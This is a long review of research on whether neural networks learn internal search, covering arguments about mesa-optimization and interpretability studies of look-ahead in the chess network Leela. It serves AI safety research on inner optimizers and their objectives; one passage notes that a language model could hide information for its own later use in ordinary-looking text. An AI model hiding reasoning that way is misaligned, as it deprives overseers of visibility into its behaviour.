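Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), argues that the compression argument uses the wrong measure of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a job, does not include how long the program takes to run. An extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow for all but the shortest lists. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. Vendrov thinks this habit makes explicit search seem more natural than it is.

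Training a neural network means looking for the parameters that make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov's example is a network limited to 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any computation or memory the network uses for search is unavailable for running a better policy directly.

Chess shows how much computation and memory search can require. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so searching every line three half-moves deep (a move, the opponent's reply and another move) leads to 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 positions. Vendrov's budget of 5 billion operations allows about 185,000 for each. A network that doesn't search can use all 5 billion on the current position. Memory is even more limited. If the network held all 27,000 positions at once, each would get less than 4 bytes, while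 a plain encoding of a chessboard at four bits per square takes 32. A conventional chess program avoids the memory problem by examining positions one after another, but this takes far more than 50 serial steps.

The dispute also concerns which networks training favors. Vendrov holds that gradient descent tends to find networks with a low norm, meaning a small sum of squared weights, and that a low norm is different from a short description. A thousand weights of 0.01 have a squared sum of 0.1, while a single weight of 1 has a squared sum of 1. A large collection of rules with small weights can therefore have a lower norm than one rule with a large weight, even if the collection takes much longer to describe. In the comments on johnswentworth's essay about general search, Lucius Bushnaq replied that norm and description length may be roughly equivalent measures, because networks with fewer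 independent features occupy broader regions of parameter space and are easier for training to find. Vendrov agreed that a proof of this would matter a great deal to the argument.

Vendrov allows some exceptions. Randomly generated mazes may have no shortcuts to exploit, so a network loses little by searching, and a bias towards simplicity could then favor search. The argument also doesn't cover control processes such as thermostats. It implies that human evolution is a poor precedent for neural networks, because a genome is much too small to specify a brain connection by connection. This put evolution under pressure to find compact descriptions. Gradient descent isn't under the same pressure because it sets every weight directly.

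The best game-playing programs fit both views. AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of positions before each move, using a search procedure that its engineers wrote by hand and placed around the network. Hubinger and colleagues take this as showing that games like chess need search, and they think it plausible that a network playing chess well on its own would have to learn something like a tree search. Vendrov contrasts AlphaZero with AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a very high level and very probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. Vendrov thinks AlphaZero's network probably doesn't search either when it runs without the surrounding procedure, but is less sure in this case because the network was trained to imitate the results of a search.

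### Direct and amortised optimization

The AlphaZero case suggests that a network can absorb the results of optimization without doing any itself. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, makes this idea more precise. A direct optimizer works out the best response to a situation when the situation arises:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a R(s, a),$$

where $R(s,a)$ scores action $a$ in situation $s$. An amortised optimizer learns from examples of situations $s_i$ and good actions $a_i$. In a simple version, training finds the parameters

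$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(s_i), a_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error, and the network then answers every new situation with $f_{\theta^*}(s)$. "Amortised" is a term from accounting. Training is expensive, but the cost is spread over a great many cheap answers.

Direct and amortised optimizers behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Given enough computing power, a direct chess optimizer needs only the rules of the game, and it can find moves unlike any it has made before. An amortised one has to train on millions of games, and its play in an unusual position depends on how well it generalizes from them. Practical systems often combine the two. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, uses a network to suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and a direct search to choose among the moves. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*,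 a commentary on the essay, recommends treating them as two ends of a spectrum.

Most of machine learning trains amortised optimizers. The question about mesa-optimizers is whether this training ever produces a direct optimizer inside the network. It might, because for some problems the best way to predict the solution is to solve the problem. Millidge thinks this is possible, but hard within a single forward pass because it lacks loops and branching. Direct optimization is more feasible across several passes, where a language model could even hide information for its own later use in ordinary-looking text.

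In the discussion of the essay, one reader objected that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that feed-forward networks (those without loops) can compute a very wide range of functions. A small example supports the objection. Suppose a network has to find the $x$ that minimizes $(x-3)^2$, and each layer takes one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.25. Each layer then computes

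$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.25 \cdot 2(x_k - 3) = 0.5\,x_k + 1.5.$$

Starting from 0, four layers give 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and about 2.81. Each repetition has its own layer, so the network approaches the best answer by repeated improvement without needing a loop. Some comparisons don't need repetition. A wide network could score 30 chess moves in parallel in one layer and pick the highest score soon afterwards. Millidge mentions a possible real case, the discovery that transformers can learn to fit lines to examples in their input, perhaps by running something like gradient descent internally.

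How much this matters depends on how much the internal steps contribute to the network's performance. Vendrov would not call a network "very search-like" if it took five steps of gradient descent and owed most of its performance to a good starting point. That seems a fair judgment of how search-like such a network is. But a fixed number of layers rules out only deep, exhaustive search, so a network could still compare a few dozen options or improve a first guess a handful of times.

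### Search made of heuristics

The calculation with 27,000 positions assumes that a network examines every legal move, which no good chess program does. If a heuristic picks the three most promising moves at each turn, looking three half-moves ahead produces only 27 final positions, and Vendrov's budget allows about 185 million operations for each. The heuristic will sometimes discard the best move, so the search becomes somewhat less reliable. A commenter on Vendrov's post expected networks to end up doing something like this, with many heuristics about what usually works and a much more efficient search that uses them.

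If researchers examined the parts of such a network, they would find heuristics nearly everywhere. Some would propose moves, others would evaluate positions, and the part that compared the results might be very small.

Vendrov replied that search becomes less search-like as it becomes more efficient, and that at the limit, a process that never considers a bad option isn't searching at all. Vendrov would also say that people do little searching when they solve a hard problem, since they may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly. This is partly a dispute about words. A network that compares 27 lines of play by some evaluation counts as searching in the sense used here, however much of its performance comes from heuristics.

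Johnswentworth answers that the compute-efficiency argument is about the wrong kind of search, one that generates and tests whole plans. A routine that breaks a problem into pieces has to solve each piece as a problem with its own goal, so it helps if the routine can take any goal. Heuristics needn't make the routine less general, because they tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, knowing which passages in a maze are dead ends helps with reaching almost any destination in it. Thane Ruthenis added in the comments that agents often face situations for which they can't have memorized a response, which puts direct pressure on them to be general.

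Vendrov found part of this convincing. Vendrov wrote that the existence of general methods for generating heuristics was a strong argument for expecting inner optimizers that resemble A*, a path-finding algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to choose where to search next, and added the point to the original post as a caveat. The argument from subproblems seemed weaker to Vendrov in the case of transformers, which can't call the same routine repeatedly within a forward pass.

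*Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes an intermediate case, a chess grandmaster with one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time for an elaborate search and relies on heuristics, but years of careful search helped to form them. The essay suggests that mesa-optimization in current networks may be similar, a messy stack of heuristics that approximate parts of an optimization process. The one-second grandmaster isn't an optimizer by the strict definition, but may choose moves that are hard to distinguish from an optimizer's.

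*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* goes furthest in treating heuristics as basic. Its "Heuristics Hypothesis" holds that neural networks compute by combining many simple, local and interpretable functions learned from the training data, and that advanced AI may require only learning enough of these functions and how to combine them. A single forward pass might use between a thousand and a million of them. The post explicitly allows for search and planning, and proposes that heuristics implement them.

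In the maze from the beginning, one set of rules could count the open squares along the north corridor, another could count those along the east corridor, and a last rule could output the direction with the lower count. Each rule is simple enough to qualify as a heuristic, since the post's examples of heuristics include arithmetic operations and if-then statements. Together the rules perform internal search, because they compare two candidate routes by length and choose the shorter.

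The obvious objection is that the hypothesis can't be falsified. The post concedes that basically anything can be decomposed into heuristics if the bag may be of any size, and that its hypothesis is consistent with every account of how future systems will behave. Such a decomposition doesn't rule out search, since a computer running a conventional chess program consists of simple logic gates and the program still searches. The post relies instead on the claim that people will be able to understand the decomposition. This is easier to test, but it concerns interpretability and doesn't settle whether networks search internally.

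Step 2 of the original argument has the opposite problem because it needs a narrower meaning of "heuristics" than the hypothesis uses. In this narrower sense, the rules are largely independent, and the network adds up their outputs without first assembling and comparing candidate plans. Evidence that a network has simple parts isn't evidence that it works this way. Researchers also have to show how the parts combine, and in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, local rules seem to combine to produce planning.

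### What a partial explanation can rule out

Showing that a network contains no search is harder than identifying some heuristics in it, because it requires an explanation that covers everything that matters to the network's behaviour. Suppose heuristics alone choose the right move in 95 of 100 chess positions, and a small search mechanism changes the choice in the other five. An explanation that includes only the heuristics will reproduce 95 per cent of the network's moves and look nearly complete, even though it omits the search.

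The existing explanations have bigger gaps than this, as the ablations in Othello-GPT showed. The unexplained parts needn't contain anything like search, and in that network there is little reason to think they do. But the size of the gaps limits how much anyone can conclude from the explained parts.

The methods also recover simple heuristics more easily than complex data structures, so researchers should expect to find more heuristics whatever networks are doing. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* calls this a streetlight effect. *Searching for Search* gives a more specific reason why researchers might miss search. An efficient search would probably use a compressed description of the problem, as chess masters do when they remember a familiar group of pawns as one unit. The more a network compresses its candidate plans, the harder they are to distinguish from noise.

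A network's behavior may also have more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained very small networks on logical functions so that possible explanations could be checked exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler operations can be combined in several ways to compute XOR. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

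The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that do the whole job when everything else is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

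Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks, very different from language models. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, so networks with many tasks may leave less room for ambiguity. But the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. If incompatible explanations can pass the same tests, an explanation based on heuristics can pass them without ruling out search. The same caution applies to claims that a network does search.

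There is more than one description of how Othello-GPT tracks the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes the process as many independent local rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a later bachelor's thesis, uses a single template that specifies a square, a direction and the number of discs to flip. These descriptions may not conflict, but the first makes the network look like a loose collection of tricks and the second makes it look like one procedure applied many times.

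Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that a network must match a proposed algorithm if it runs it, but a match doesn't guarantee that it does. They propose a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first specifying it. For each network, they generate variants that should preserve the algorithm, for instance by changing components that don't affect the behaviour. They then check whether the two networks' internal representations are as similar to each other as each network's are to those of its own variants.

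To calibrate the method, they built transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. The method could therefore distinguish networks that give nearly the same answers in different ways. In principle, researchers could use it to compare a trained network with one they had built to search, but a low score would show only that the trained network doesn't search in that particular way.

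### How far should the findings move an estimate?

A rough calculation with Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on the choice of task. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a certain kind of training tends to produce internal search where search would help. Let $E$ be the finding that a network trained in this way uses parallel heuristics, with no sign of search. Then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}.$$

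The numbers that follow are made up for illustration, and they start from even odds, $P(H) = 0.5$.

Suppose the task doesn't need search, as with adding numbers or listing legal moves. Researchers would then expect to find heuristics whichever hypothesis is true. If the probability of the finding is 0.9 under $H$ and 0.95 otherwise, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5} \approx 0.49.$$

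Finding heuristics in Othello-GPT is only weak evidence against an inner optimizer. The evidence is weaker still if heuristics are close to the best that the model's architecture allows, as one reader of the 2024 report suggested.

On a task that rewards search, the same finding is much more informative. Under $H$ it would now be surprising, with a probability of perhaps 0.3, since the researchers would have had to overlook the search or study one of the networks that didn't develop it. If its probability is 0.9 when $H$ is false, the estimate falls to

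$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.25.$$

About 20 independent findings of the uninformative kind would have the same effect as this one. In practice even 20 wouldn't be enough, because studies that use similar methods on similar tasks aren't independent. If search is hard to detect with one probe, repeating the experiment with that probe on another arithmetic task will not reveal it.

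The 0.3 probability of finding only heuristics under $H$ is for fairly good methods. If researchers would overlook search more often, so that this probability is 0.6, the estimate falls only to 0.4. Gaps in circuit explanations raise the probability of finding only heuristics under $H$, because they make it more likely that a network with search would look like one without it.

The calculation applies to search within a forward pass, since that is what the experiments examine. It does not change the probability that a network searches by writing out its reasoning. It also provides little evidence about whether an internal search would have a simple objective, because $H$ would still be true of a network that compared plans by scattered and inconsistent criteria.

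Positive findings can be stronger evidence than negative ones. If each study of the task that rewards search reports either heuristics alone or search, the original figures of 0.3 and 0.9 imply that a report of search has a probability of 0.7 when $H$ is true and 0.1 when it is false. Such a report raises the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.88. Chess is an obvious task in which to look for search.

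## Does a chess network look ahead, or recognise patterns?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is one of the strongest chess programs in the world. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with a hand-written search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for every legal move (its policy) and an estimate of who will win (its value). The external search uses these outputs to decide which lines of play to explore, and the program plays the move it explored most often.

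The network can also play without the external search, choosing each move in a single forward pass. A bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network this way reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. People who play that well work out future moves in their heads. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Erik Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network does something similar.

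The version studied is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what the network stores at a given square in each layer. To score a move, the output stage uses only the vectors at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Any information from other squares that affects the score must therefore reach one of those two squares by the last layer.

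### What the network learned from

Leela's network learned from search, even though it can play without it. Its developers trained this version on games in which an earlier Leela network played with the external search switched on. As Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the procedure, training pushes the policy towards the proportions in which the search explored the available moves:

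$$\pi(m) = \frac{N(m)}{\sum_k N(k)}, \qquad L = -\sum_m \pi(m)\,\log p(m).$$

Here $N(m)$ is the number of times the search visited move $m$, $p(m)$ is the probability the network gives that move, and $L$ is the loss that training reduces. Suppose 600 of the search's 800 visits go to a knight sacrifice that looks terrible at first sight. To minimise $L$, the network has to give the sacrifice a probability of 75 per cent, and it has only one forward pass to recognise that the move is good.

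Leela is close to an ideal case for internal look-ahead because its training targets come from a search. In Millidge's terms, the network is an amortised optimizer that learns from the results of a direct one. But the targets contain only the search's visit counts, not the lines it examined, so if the network looks ahead, it learned to do so without being shown those lines. Look-ahead in Leela would also be weaker evidence of look-ahead in networks whose training targets don't come from a search.

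### One puzzle

Chess players name squares by column (a to h) and row (1 to 8). In Jenner and colleagues' main example, the black king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the column in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

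A player who considers only the first move sees White giving away a knight. To choose that move for the right reason, the player has to take account of the rook's arrival on h4. The researchers wanted many puzzles like this, in which simple heuristics would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded any in which a tiny network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent, because they needed to know which future line to look for. Finally, the opponent's reply had to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles were left.

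For each puzzle, they made an altered board by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose alterations that ruined the winning move for Leela but hardly changed the tiny network's output. In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and the black king, so a piece there would block the mate. They then patched activations from the altered board into the run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time.

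They measured the effect in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the other square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands. Patching that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. In the example, then, the probability the network gives to putting a knight on g6 depends heavily on what it has stored at h4, an empty square that no piece will reach until White's next turn.

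The information on h4 has to get to g6, and one attention head seems to carry it. The researchers patched all 360 heads one at a time and found that head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. It often attends from the landing square of the first move to the landing square of the third. Setting that attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

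Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after it moves. The researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In longer puzzles, they blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the square where the third move lands. They left the connection back to the piece's starting square intact, so that the network could still represent the move itself but not its consequences. In 60 per cent of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces in the same way had little effect.

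Finally, they trained a probe with the same form as an attention score:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left((U h_y)^\top (V h_{t_1}) + c\right).$$

The probe takes the landing square of the first move, $t_1$, and gives every square $y$ a probability of being the landing square of the third, $t_3$. The vectors $h$ are Leela's activations at those squares, and training the probe fits $U$, $V$ and $c$. After layer 12, the probe found the right square 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights was right 15 per cent of the time, so the probe's own training doesn't explain all of its accuracy on Leela.

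The probe supports claim 1 of the five set out at the start, that a future step can be decoded. The interventions support claim 2, that the network uses that step. Jenner and colleagues did not test claim 3, that the network compares different lines of play. They also can't describe the algorithm the network uses, and they warn that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

The results are also uneven across puzzles. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Most effects are much weaker in the remaining 17 per cent, where cutting the special connection in L12H12 has less effect than cutting the rest of the head. So the clearest evidence comes from one family of tactics, in which White sacrifices material and follows through.

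In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Filan asked how the network uses the future move. Jenner described two possibilities that the experiments don't distinguish. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and find a move that prepares it, or it might go through its available moves and judge each by what could follow.

### A pattern that covers several moves

A commenter on Jenner's post about the paper offered a different explanation for these results. The network could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often strong when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h column. It would apply this pattern too widely at first, then learn the exceptions with more training, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check.

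A network that worked like this would also need information about the state of h4. Patching h4 would therefore make its output worse, and a probe could identify h4 as important, even though the network never followed the line from one position to the next. The commenter concluded that these methods can't, even in principle, distinguish look-ahead from the recognition of multi-move patterns.

The commenter says the two differ in how they generalize. Suppose no training game had contained a bishop dropping back to block this checkmate. A pattern-matching network would have no basis for treating the bishop on d2 as an exception, whereas a network that played the line through internally could find the block using what it had learned about bishops in general.

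Jenner answered that there is a continuum between looking ahead and recognising patterns. A network might learn the exception only for a rook on h4, or for any rook check along the h column, any rook checkmate, checkmates by bishops as well, or even attacks that trap a queen instead of a king. The narrow end looks like memorised patterns and the broad end like a general algorithm. Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle, and that the attention heads point to mechanisms shared across many kinds of position.

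The commenter also proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to a forced checkmate, but leaving one tactic out of the checkmate examples. The network would still learn to play that tactic's moves. If it looks ahead, it should follow those moves to the end and predict the mate, and if it relies on patterns it should fail. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the omitted tactic was very narrow, but was unsure about a broad one, such as all checkmates along the back row. The result would also depend on how much computation the two outputs share.

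The objection weakens claim 2 but doesn't refute it. The patching results show that Leela's choice depends on information tied to a particular future move. They don't show whether the network represents this information as a move it will make or as another condition on the current board. A single head makes the same connection in thousands of different positions, which is hard to explain if the network memorised each tactic separately, though many patterns could share one component.

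### A test with composed problems

The same critic then used Leela's value output to test for look-ahead. A player who finds a forced checkmate becomes sure of winning, even in a position that looked lost. If Leela picks the right move because it has followed the line to mate, its estimated chance of winning should jump too.

The test used chess puzzles that people had composed, which look quite unlike positions from ordinary games. The critic started with 193,704 puzzles and removed those with unusual rules, faulty solutions or more than one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the remaining 1,895.

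If Leela followed each line to its end, longer mates should have been harder for it, as they are for people and search programs, but it solved them more often than shorter ones. The critic's explanation is that composers of short problems put their surprises into the first move because they have few later moves to put them in. Leela's estimated chance of winning was also much lower than a player who had seen the mate would give. It averaged around 40 per cent in the problems Leela solved, whatever the length of the mate, and around 30 per cent in those it didn't. Even in solved problems, the estimate fell to about zero when White was far behind in material.

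Jenner replied that these problems were probably too hard for Leela, which often found the first move because it looked natural, without calculating why it worked. Selecting puzzles with a weaker network was meant to exclude such cases. Jenner predicted that the weaker network would give the right first moves in the composed problems a fair probability, that Leela would often get later moves wrong, and that patching would have smaller effects on these problems. The critic had considered this selection method but expected people to object that the puzzles had been picked because networks are bad at them.

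Each side can fairly object to how the other selected its positions. The composed problems include many that Leela gets right without understanding them, so an average over all of them could hide look-ahead in a minority. Jenner's puzzles are 2.5 per cent of a collection that already consisted of tactical positions, so results on them can't show how much look-ahead contributes to ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their patching experiments with Leela's estimated chance of winning, so that estimate does depend on the future move, at least on these puzzles.

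The critic and Jenner disagree less than it first appears. The critic accepts that Leela might occasionally look ahead while relying mostly on patterns, but thinks the results rule out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of its strength. Jenner finds it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of that strength, and expects most of the parameters to store knowledge and patterns, but thinks "ruling out" goes too far.

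### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, which are the player's own third and fourth. Probes still identified the seventh move's destination square more often than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was low, and patching suggested a similar limit.

Cruz also grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice on g6 is in group "112", because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in group "11223", where the opponent answers each of the player's first two moves by capturing on the same square. It had almost no effect in group "11233", where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to.

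The head L12H12 seems to respond when a piece moves, the opponent captures it, and the player then moves elsewhere, whether this happens on moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7. This makes it harder to explain L12H12 as part of one memorised tactic, but the head isn't a general look-ahead mechanism. When all three moves of a short puzzle land on different squares, no single head matters much. L12H12 also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in lines that don't.

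### Do alternative lines compete?

Cruz tested claim 3 on 609 puzzles with two good continuations, A and B, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Damaging the information at the square where B's third move lands often made Leela more likely to start line A, and vice versa. Information about the line Leela doesn't play therefore affects its choice of move.

Claim 3 requires this kind of intervention on a rejected route, but the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so lowering B's score automatically raises A's probability. If two moves have equal scores and an intervention cuts one score by 1 unit, the other move goes from 50 to 73 per cent without any change to its own score. Two independent pattern detectors, one for each line, would produce the same result. Cruz found that L12H12 moves information within each line but not between them, and acknowledges that the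 study can't show whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

Jenner told Filan about an unpublished test that avoids this problem. It used a few hand-made positions in which either of two first moves leads to checkmate, and it measured the value output, which doesn't divide a fixed total among the moves. Leela's evaluation stayed high when one of the moves was disrupted, but disrupting both lowered it by much more than one would expect from the separate effects. This would make sense if the network took the better of two options. The evidence is anecdotal, because such positions are hard to find automatically and Jenner's team never tested this systematically. If the result held up across many positions, it would be better evidence for claim 3 than the published results.

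Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied competing moves in BT4, a newer Leela network. For every attention and MLP layer, they trained a substitute that breaks the layer's computation into features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each position, they took the network's two favourite moves and found the 100 features with the most influence on each. On average, the shared features made up 7.05 per cent of all the distinct features in the two sets combined, which is about 13 features in common out of 100. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell to 1.63 per cent, or about 3 features.

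The features behind one move also affected each other far more than they affected the features behind the rival move. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning. The result suggests that the network computes support for each move largely separately, and that these computations interact only near the output.

This is evidence that BT4 evaluates several candidate moves at once, which covers part of claim 3. But a network that recognised a separate pattern for each move would also have little overlap between pathways. To show that BT4 evaluates candidate futures as well as candidate moves, someone would have to show that each pathway contains the likely reply and what comes after it. Lin and colleagues describe individual positions where a pathway seems to include later moves, but their overlap measurements don't test for this.

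Lin and colleagues' most detailed example is a position where BT4 misses a checkmate in one move, in which White's queen captures a pawn on h7. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and prefers a pawn capture, at 35.8 per cent. When they removed a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the winning move rose to 91.7 per cent. Switching off the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. They attribute the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. A procedure that tried each legal move and checked whether the game was over would never make this mistake, so BT4's parallel computation is not a procedure of that kind.

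### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Sandmann and colleagues found many more cases where some other consideration outweighs the correct move. They returned to the 15-layer network and read off the move it would choose if the computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output was a worse move. When they selected puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

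An intermediate layer could find the right move by luck, because the middle layers favour checks and captures and puzzles often begin with one. To test whether look-ahead was involved, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict it up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. They also examined forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 moved it out of first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. Look-ahead therefore helps to find some of these solutions, though in most cases the correct move still ranked first without that connection.

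In 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. The researchers measured how much each layer's preferred moves improve features such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that the late layers shift towards safe play. They then changed the activations near the end of the network to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on its choice of move. The modified network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

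The figure is strong evidence that a preference for safety plays a part. It is less clear that the adjustment only uncovers answers the network had already worked out. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. It solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so making a network more willing to sacrifice will improve its score whether or not it has looked ahead.

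In ordinary games the late layers help a lot. In a tournament against versions of itself that stopped early, the full network had a rating of 2268, while the version without the last layer reached 1670. A preference for safe moves is probably right most of the time and wrong in the rare positions that people collect as puzzles.

To check whether the training targets could explain the network's errors, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search spent 93.1 per cent of its visits on the correct move. If these positions had occurred in training, the network would have been trained towards the solution. So the network hasn't fully learned to reproduce the search it was trained on, and its errors here come from heuristics that suit most positions.

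Forgotten puzzles also support claim 2, this time on positions where the network fails. This network appears to have both look-ahead and heuristics, and their results compete in the last few layers. Someone who found only the look-ahead would predict the wrong move in thousands of puzzles, and someone who found only the heuristics would predict the wrong move in the puzzles Leela solves. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead is always running but matters less when heuristics already give the answer.

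### More layers or more moves?

People plan further ahead as they get better at chess, and one might expect a stronger network to do the same. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied a related question in Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes a playing strength as an input, so it can play like a beginner or an expert with the same parameters.

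Litman removed each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at settings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total change from removing the heads in layer $\ell$ one by one, the average depth of the computation is

$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}.$$

Between the lowest and highest settings, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, and just over half a layer deeper for forks by other pieces. These shifts are sizeable because Maia-3 has only eight layers. One early head contributed about the same at every setting, while two later heads that matter for knight forks contributed four to eight times as much at the highest setting as at the lowest.

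A deeper layer may just compute a more specialised feature of the current board rather than represent a later move, despite the similarity to human planning that Litman points out. The puzzle results suggest something like this. If the extra layers helped the network look further ahead, the shift should be larger for longer checkmates. Compared with the best other move in the same position, the winning move shifted by an extra 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, with overlapping margins of error. Even blunders moved deeper as the setting rose.

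Litman did not test whether Maia-3 represents future moves, so the study doesn't address claim 1. Maia-3 learned from human games rather than from the output of a search, so applying the methods of Jenner and colleagues to it would help show how much of Leela's look-ahead is due to its unusual training.

### Is there an objective behind the moves?

Claim 4 requires the choice of move to follow an internal evaluation. Leela contains some kind of evaluation, since its developers trained a value output to predict the results of games. But the policy doesn't use that output to choose moves. The two are separate small modules on top of the same 15 layers.

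The network's value output can also disagree with its choice of move. For the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela on the position after the correct move and on the position after the move it had chosen. The value output favoured the correct move in 97.0 per cent of cases, so comparing the two moves this way would nearly always have avoided the mistake. However, the comparison takes two further forward passes, and the evaluation it uses may not be available anywhere inside the original pass.

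The interventions that do change Leela's choices act on narrower considerations. In the position with the missed checkmate, Lin and colleagues copied a feature for "an enemy rook covers this square" onto h7, where it didn't apply, and the probability of the winning capture fell from 28.8 to 9.3 per cent. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats had a similarly direct effect in the forgotten puzzles. These results come close to claim 4, because the interventions change how the network rates a move without changing the board. But they suggest that Leela uses many partial criteria spread across its layers, much as Rohin Shah predicted, and none of the studies has found a single measure that it uses to score whole lines of play.

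Jenner wrote in the post that any search in Leela would probably be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and that it could work without explicitly representing the goal of winning. Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela contains the retargetable kind of search in claim 5. In the comments, Jenner added that the results so far weren't enough to tell whether Leela's play is actually aimed at winning or at something else that usually goes along with winning.

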